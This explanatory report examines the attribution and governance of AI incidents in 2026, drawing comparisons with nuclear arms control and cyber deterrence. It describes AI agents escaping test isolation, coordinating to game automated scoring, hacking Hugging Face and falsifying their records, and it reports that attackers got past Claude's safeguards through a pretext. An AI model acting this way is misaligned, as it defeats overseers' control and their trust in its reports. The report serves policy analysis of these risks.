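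Rivals can also count much of each other's nuclear hardware. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their arsenals in 1972, they capped launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine tubes, largely because satellites could photograph launchers but not count the warheads on each missile. A later treaty, New START, added inspections and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. The counts were never complete, and Israel has still not confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but the counts gave each superpower a fair idea of what the other could do.

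Most nuclear powers have shown they had a working bomb by exploding one, and explosions leave traces. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within a week, which let Truman announce the test in September 1949, before Moscow did. An international network of more than 300 stations and laboratories now records shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's tests.

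A bomb hidden in a shipping container would be harder to trace than a missile, but scientists could still study the debris. The mix of isotopes shows whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium and gives clues about the reactor or enrichment plant that made the material. This analysis takes time, requires reference samples, and identifies the source of the material rather than the person who placed the bomb. Even so, a government considering giving a weapon to terrorists would have to expect investigators to trace the material back to it.

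### Cyberattacks and "defend forward"

Hackers leave evidence too, but much of it is easy to fake or borrow. In April 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. A month later one of those tools helped the WannaCry worm spread around the world. The United States eventually blamed North Korea for the attack, though anyone judging only by the tool's origin would have blamed the United States.

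*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan of King's College London, describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technicians establish how the intruders got in. Analysts combine this with other intelligence to work out what kind of operation it was and who could have mounted it. Political leaders decide who is responsible and whether to say so. Some uncertainty remains at each level, and how much depends on time, money and how careful the attacker was. Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it" because the amount of effort depends on the political stakes.

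The NotPetya attack of June 2017 began in Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military nearly eight months later. Part of the delay was due to the investigation, but governments also had to agree on what to say and what they could reveal without exposing their sources.

Slow and disputed attribution makes it hard to threaten retaliation, but the American scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett saw a more basic problem with deterrence. They argued in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that networks keep rivals in constant contact. Intrusions take few resources, and most do too little harm to justify a military response. A state can therefore steal a great deal in small amounts while its victim waits for an attack big enough to punish. They recommended that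 the United States contest hostile hackers continuously instead.

The US government did roughly this in 2018. That spring, Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, published a vision statement built around persistence. In September, the Pentagon's new cyber strategy committed it to "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile operations "at their source", including those well short of war. Harknett had recently been a visiting scholar at Cyber Command, so the article's ideas reached the doctrine unusually directly. According to American press reports, the command cut the internet connection of a Russian company that spread propaganda on the day of the midterm elections that November.

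The new doctrine has a mixed record. In 2020 Russian intelligence spent months inside American government networks through a compromised software update, and a private security firm discovered the intrusion before the government did. Defending forward has the advantage of depending less on public proof, since disabling a hacker's server stops the operation whoever is paying for it. But it also means that American operators now work inside foreign networks in peacetime, which makes it harder for Washington to persuade anyone that an American intrusion was an accident.

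### A commercial technology with no visible test

Private companies build frontier AI and decide when to use it. They run new models on their own programming and research for weeks or months before releasing them to customers, and they never release some models. This internal use is a form of deployment and carries risks. A May 2026 METR report on models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

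After release, the same AI model may serve hospitals, students and hackers, whereas missiles have no comparable everyday civilian use. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. Theft of the weights could also put a model beyond its developer's control, since a stolen copy works as well as the original.

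Rivals can also imitate a model without its weights. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the agencies thought this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing rejected the claim as groundless. By using the word "awareness", the agencies held the Chinese government partly responsible without alleging that it gave an order.

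AI development produces no visible signal like the flash of a nuclear test. Satellites can photograph a data centre and measure its heat, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers learn what a model can do by running evaluations that outsiders can't detect, and then choose what to publish. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had the research model behind the July attack only because an evaluation went wrong.

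### Who ordered it, which model did it, and who answers for it

In an ordinary hacking case, investigators mainly want to know who gave the instruction. If AI agents carry out the attack, investigators also have to ask which model acted and which developer is responsible for it, and the answers can point to different countries.

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. After noticing suspicious activity that September, it had concluded that hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by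 posing as employees of a legitimate security firm.

Anthropic could identify which model had acted because the traffic passed through its own servers. It also took some responsibility for the model by banning the accounts and warning the victims. Identifying who had instructed the model was a separate matter. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish its evidence.

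Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained almost immediately that Anthropic's report on the attack contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders check a claim against their own records. Private firms have met a much higher standard before. When the American company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of espionage in 2013, it named the unit, described its building in Shanghai and released more than 3,000 indicators. Critics also doubted that Claude had acted as independently as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic itself reported that the model sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated what it had found, and the day after publishing the report, the company had to correct a claim about the attack's speed.

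Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for export controls on China, so it had reasons to publicise the case, although doing so meant admitting that spies had used its product for real break-ins. Its account of what Claude did is fairly credible because it held the logs. Its claim about the Chinese state may well be right, but outsiders cannot verify it.

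If the same group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no company would have had logs. Investigators would have had to rely on the older methods that Rid and Buchanan described, and might never have learned which model the group used.

### An attack that nobody ordered

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had reconstructed the attack in detail and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agent ran on. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one.

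Both guesses were wrong. On July 19 a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, and the next day OpenAI's investigators connected it to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and went public on July 21. Attribution took about nine days from the start of the main break-in, far less than in the NotPetya case, but only because the responsible company identified itself.

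The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had given each agent a separate exercise and meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. Some of the exercises were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to fool the automatic scoring. Roughly 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

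No human instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had instructed them to use only one specified method for each exercise. The agents then gave each other assignments. METR estimates that one agent, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments, and that others delegated its work further. The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. The assignments were orders of a sort, but they trace back to another copy of a model, not to a person who wanted Hugging Face's data.

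METR attributes about 95 percent of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. This is good evidence, though not as solid as a seismograph reading. About 7 percent of the examined agent records contained entries the agents had falsified. These looked like small experiments, and investigators could not rule out that they had missed more. Three people also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of the reading. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

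OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it described their conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true of the attack itself, but people did decide to run the tests with fewer safeguards. In late May, one internal team had also seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but those who handled a related security problem in July did not recognize the significance of this.

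A company can accept responsibility in a blog post without being legally liable. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and former hacker, told Straight Arrow that hacking law depends on whether "you knowingly hack a website" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). A company that did not know what its agents were doing may not have committed that offence, although Hugging Face might still have a civil claim for negligence.

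No American law clearly required OpenAI to explain the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in the first days other AI executives publicly asked for details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI later set the terms of METR's inquiry, which focused on a single week, and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR said that it had noted any omissions important to its conclusions. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who wants a law requiring such reports, said he could not even be sure the incident was unprecedented because reporting was voluntary, according to the Indian Express.

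### Racing, deterring and pacing

Governments set the pace of the nuclear arms race and could compare their stockpiles, whereas companies set the pace in AI. A government that wants its country to win may not know which AI systems its own firms are using internally. A lead in AI is also less secure than a nuclear one, because a competitor can copy weights, imitate outputs or download an open model. This weakens the case for accepting large risks to stay a few months ahead.

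Threatening retaliation can deter an attack only if the defender knows whom to threaten and that party decides whether to attack. When no one ordered an attack, the defender may know whom to threaten, but there is no decision to attack that the threat could influence. Threatening to punish OpenAI's agents would have been pointless, and threatening the American government would have been nearly so, because officials had not chosen the attack and could not have called it off. Threats can still influence earlier decisions, by giving companies a reason to contain their models and governments a reason to make them do so. States already make this argument about hackers whom another country tolerates on its soil.

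Deterrence by sabotage avoids the problem of proof, but the rival still has to detect the danger in advance. In July, the developer's own managers went weeks without understanding what their models were doing. Spies inside the company's network might have noticed sooner, or they might have mistaken the agents for somebody else's hackers.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the July incident in arguing for pacing, which means slowing or stopping development at certain points so that safety work can keep up. Such a rule needs a threshold that outsiders can check. Release dates are easy to observe, but they would miss the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI never meant to release it. The voluntary American process for testing models before release has the same gap. Test scores come closer to measuring the danger, but AI agents can try to falsify them in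 a way that a bomb cannot alter seismograph readings, and the July agents spent days trying to do so.

The nuclear comparison holds best for hardware. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few places can make them and nobody can build a leading model without them. Inspectors could count chips as nuclear inspectors counted launchers, but chip counts are only an indirect measure of AI capability and become less reliable as algorithms improve. Even so, large data centres are among the few parts of an AI project that two distrustful governments could both verify.

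The comparison with cyberattacks is strongest on attribution. Evidence emerges slowly, private firms often have it before governments do, and the decision to name a culprit is partly political. All of this applied to the 2025 espionage case. The comparison fits the 2026 attack less well, because cyber doctrine assumes that a person with a motive is behind an intrusion.

### The US-China incident hotline

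The Hugging Face attack involved two companies on good enough terms to talk to each other. It would have been more dangerous if the agents had ended up in a Chinese power company's network. Such a breach is plausible. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote in November that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Since the United States has announced that it works inside foreign networks, a Chinese official would have some reason to doubt an American denial.

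Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20, 2026 that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Washington later that week. The public texts are very short. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, the White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" ("SI" is the administration's new name for AI), and the Chinese State Council promised one for "AI incidents". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

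News reports compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A closer precedent is their 1971 agreement to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This was fairly easy to do because each government owned its weapons and had officers watching them. With AI, a company has to notice an incident and tell its government before that government can warn another. OpenAI could not have warned anyone during the three days in July when its agents were doing most of the damage at Hugging Face, because it did not know this was happening.

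Paul Triolo, one of the translators of China's 2017 plan and now a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would therefore first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Triolo expected one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many calls about minor intrusions and reveal each side's security failures to the other. With a high threshold, the first call might come after the damage was done.

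His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, since a government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to call to explain it. But a guilty government could use the channel to claim that an attack was an accident. A caller would therefore need evidence, such as the agents' instructions and activity records, and sharing these would also reveal to a rival how an American lab tests its best models.

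A call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine calls about small incidents would help build that habit, which favours the lower bar for calling.

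After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The rule is sensible for armies, but it would not have applied to the July attack, which started as a product test in a private company.

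## "We Must Pace the Frontier": a lab chief calls for slower progress

On September 12, 2026, about eight weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The heads of three rival companies agreed with him within a day, and by the following Monday President Trump had dismissed the idea as a conspiracy. Unlike the best-known people behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause, Amodei ran a leading lab, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

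### Two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models now do more of the work of building their successors. He calls this the start of recursive self-improvement and fears it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

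His second reason is the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He warns that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals, lists some of them. In late July, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

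METR later found that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, which supports the first reason. The botnet forecast, which covers March to September 2027, is harder to assess. If no such attack happens in that period, readers won't know whether the forecast was wrong or the precautions worked.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

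1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts, such as METR's staff, continuous access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. His precedent was banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.
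2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so he asked for government help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

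The other two steps depend heavily on the first, because no company will slow down for long if it can't tell whether its competitors have done the same.

China is the hardest part of the plan. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese labs are free to continue. He wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. They could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. Nitze in 1950 and Aschenbrenner in 2024 also wanted to negotiate only from a position of strength. The plan has the same weakness as theirs, since the other side has little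 reason to wait until it is weaker.

### How pacing differs from a pause

Under the pacing Amodei proposed, companies would keep building more capable models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models a "gold mine" of evidence about how AI goes wrong, and thinks that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable explanation of what a delay is for, although it assumes that lessons from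 today's models will apply to much stronger ones.

The September essay set no rate or threshold for progress, so nobody can say whether a lab is pacing. A pause would be easy to recognise, because a lab is either training a large model or it isn't. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and its most powerful models so far, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, one of the company's product managers, told CNBC. She described Amodei's essay accurately, but a promise that allows both of those releases is hard to break.

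### Who first said "pace"

The phrase in Amodei's title comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which his essay links to. In this statement, published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei had signed it, as had OpenAI's chief scientist and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

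Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang coined the term "pacing". They add that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement.

Companies took up the term almost immediately. On July 28, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing AI development and that Anthropic welcomed support for tools "to pace the frontier". Sam Altman said in a podcast the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" in a published letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). The phrase had been in use for more than six weeks when Amodei chose it as a title.

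Part of its appeal is that people can accept it without agreeing on much else. The July statement asked only for the ability to slow down, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought ought to be uncontroversial. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would design the tools before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried that the tools might become excessive. The 22-word statement about extinction had brought people together in much the same way in 2023.

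### Agreement on Saturday, refusal by Monday

Altman replied within hours on September 12. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. On Sunday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but said a handful of companies must not control AI.

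Altman's was the most substantial reply because it included a commitment. In a longer post on Sunday, he said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before certain training runs that it expected to increase a model's abilities significantly. OpenAI had already paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that Altman also warned of one person, company or country gaining too much power through AI. He disagreed with Amodei on one point, saying companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules.

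Musk's three words did not commit him to anything. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, which also gave him a commercial reason to be friendly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither he nor Altman had endorsed the full plan.

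Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Altman published his longer post after Trump's first refusal and still argued that pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to Business Today.

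Chinese state media attacked the essay from the opposite direction. *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The description is unfair to the proposals on evaluators but fairly accurate about the chip controls, which Amodei wants in order to keep China behind.

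Trump thought pacing would help China, while *Global Times* thought it would hurt China. Both judged it by its effect on the rivalry and ignored Amodei's question of whether safety work could keep up. In Entman's terms, they used the race as a counter-frame. Even so, on September 29 the White House published an accord with AI companies that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his proposed embedded evaluators.

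### Too weak, or too convenient

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei was winning the race he wanted to slow. Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. The listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing in history.

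Amodei's motive is hard to prove. Warning that AI may soon escape control also advertises how powerful it is, which could attract investors. But the warning gives regulators and future plaintiffs a statement to use against the company, and a company that only wanted to sell shares could have said much less. David Sacks argued that if Amodei truly believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei answers that if careful companies left the field, authoritarian states or less careful rivals would build the technology, an argument that also justifies his company's continued existence.

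Other critics feared regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape its rules to keep competitors out. A large company can afford permanent visitors, audits and lawyers more easily than a small one. Mark Zuckerberg said labs should police themselves without a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down.

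The economist Alex Tabarrok disagreed, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He argued that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. However, part of this debate had started in private, with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. After someone leaked the bill in October, one of the company's top lobbyists promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei then wrote in November that federal law should be a floor that states could build on. He had opposed an attempt in 2025 to override state laws, so this may not have been a retreat, but the leak shows that outside critics can affect what Anthropic asks for.

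Others thought pacing was not nearly enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

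In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei says a pause is undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would not apply if everyone paused, and Mowshowitz found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he believes AI can be built safely.

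### Three earlier statements from the labs

Amodei and OpenAI had each published ambitious proposals earlier in 2026, and no rival company had rallied behind them in this way.

Amodei's 20,000-word essay "The Adolescence of Technology," published on January 26, described dangers ranging from AI that escapes control to mass unemployment. He wanted regulation to begin with laws requiring AI companies to disclose what they know about the risks, with stricter rules to follow if evidence of danger grew. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but he still considered it untenable to slow AI down substantially. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, more for the remedies than for the warnings. An article in Lawfare advised legislators to copy Amodei's humility about a changing technology and his concern for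 small companies. The essay proposed no specific action for other labs.

OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" followed in April. It dealt mostly with jobs and incomes, and its ideas included a public wealth fund and trials of a shorter working week. Governments would have had to carry out most of these ideas through taxes and labour policy.

In June, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He also proposed wage insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI, faster approval of drugs that AI discovers, and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay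 reads like a Cold War playbook* focused instead on his plan for an alliance of democracies that would wall itself off from autocracies.

Two days after the Axios report, the Commerce Department blocked two models, both Anthropic's. Officials were responding to a specific flaw, not to the June essay.

Neither Amodei's fame nor his position explains the difference, because he was just as well known in June as in September and ran the same company. The severity of his request doesn't explain it either, because a government veto over new models is a stronger measure than on-site evaluators. Four other explanations are more promising.

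- **Incidents.** The Hugging Face attack turned a hypothetical danger into an event with a date and a victim. It was already eight weeks old by September 12, though METR's investigation had come out only in late August.
- **Resignations.** Alberto thinks that Coxon's departure brought safety concerns into the mainstream. It probably made the press more attentive, but a resignation gives a rival company nothing to adopt.
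- **The phrase.** "Pacing" let executives support a slowdown without asking anyone to stop. Altman had been using it since July, however, so it can't explain why the reaction came in September.
- **Rivals' endorsement.** Agreement between Altman, Musk and Amodei was news in itself, since the three are usually in dispute. But their endorsement is also part of what needs explaining.

The new element on September 12 was a promise that another company could match the same day, and Altman matched it. He also repeated Amodei's phrase "employee-like access", which is better evidence of the essay's influence than his use of "pace". The attack and the July statement had prepared him to agree, and the promise gave him a commitment he could adopt. All these changes came within about three months, so nobody can measure their separate effects.

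In Kingdon's terms, there was a recognised problem and an available proposal in September, but the president's refusal kept a federal policy window from opening fully. The labs could still take the first step without him.

### What the evaluators can see and say

Amodei had promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. He had said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

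As late as October 5, however, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a competitor. One idea was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports.

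The fear about secrets is at least partly justified. An algorithm that makes models learn faster is valuable to a rival, but an evaluator also needs to know about it to judge how fast the risk is growing.

On October 15 Anthropic announced terms much closer to its original promise, though only for one organisation. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the risk teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

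METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how the arrangement might work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them. METR had sensitive data, interviews with researchers and complete freedom to reach its own conclusions. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details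 were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up.

That second reason is strong, because a public recipe for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. It also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR works inside Anthropic only because Anthropic chose it. Mowshowitz praised the labs for letting evaluators in but concluded that they had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised. His conclusion seems slightly harsh about METR's access at Anthropic, but it is accurate for the other evaluators.

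At OpenAI, access became part of a dispute over firings. On October 9 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

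In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues deny having leaked to the press. They argue that if employees can be suddenly dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right, but either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Access to a company's computers is less useful if its staff are afraid to explain what is on them. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and it seems to have had this kind of problem in mind.

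### Five principles for a law

On November 30, eleven days after the stock market listing, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress make much of this compulsory. He outlined five principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic says it does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before training, internal use and release, and public reports of serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
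| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Holds back new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has given METR this access, with exceptions |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successors | Waits 14 days |
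| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching safeguards | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

Under the fifth principle, a law could instead cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Amodei prefers thresholds, which a regulator would set. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules. That makes the capture theory a little less convincing, because a company writing rules for its own benefit would usually ask for protection from lawsuits in return.

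Mowshowitz doubted that the first two principles would have much effect. Leading labs already test their models before release, and he thought a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements without revealing much.

#### Fourteen days or ninety

The waiting period is the most original of the five. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Safety work would be exempt, and a regulator could extend the wait.

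If each new model has to help build the next one, and doing so takes four months, a 14-day wait makes each cycle about 12 percent longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75 percent longer. If AI becomes so good at research that building a successor takes almost no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations of models a year, while a 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four. The rule therefore matters most in the situation Amodei fears, but Anthropic's own 14-day wait would do little to prevent it. He has said the company may lengthen its wait.

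A waiting period limits how often models improve, but not how much they improve each time. It also applies only to models that are much stronger than earlier ones, so a lab could try to divide one large advance into several small ones. Somebody would have to define "much stronger", and the evaluators would have to notice if a lab was cheating.

The law would bind only American companies, which Amodei writes are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every wait delayed them by a full 90 days and Chinese labs lost no time, two to four generations of models would use up that lead. The lead would shrink more slowly than this, because other research would continue during each wait and Chinese labs have fewer chips. Still, the potential loss shows why he combines the speed limit with demands to block chip shipments to China and cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres.

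#### The six-week delay

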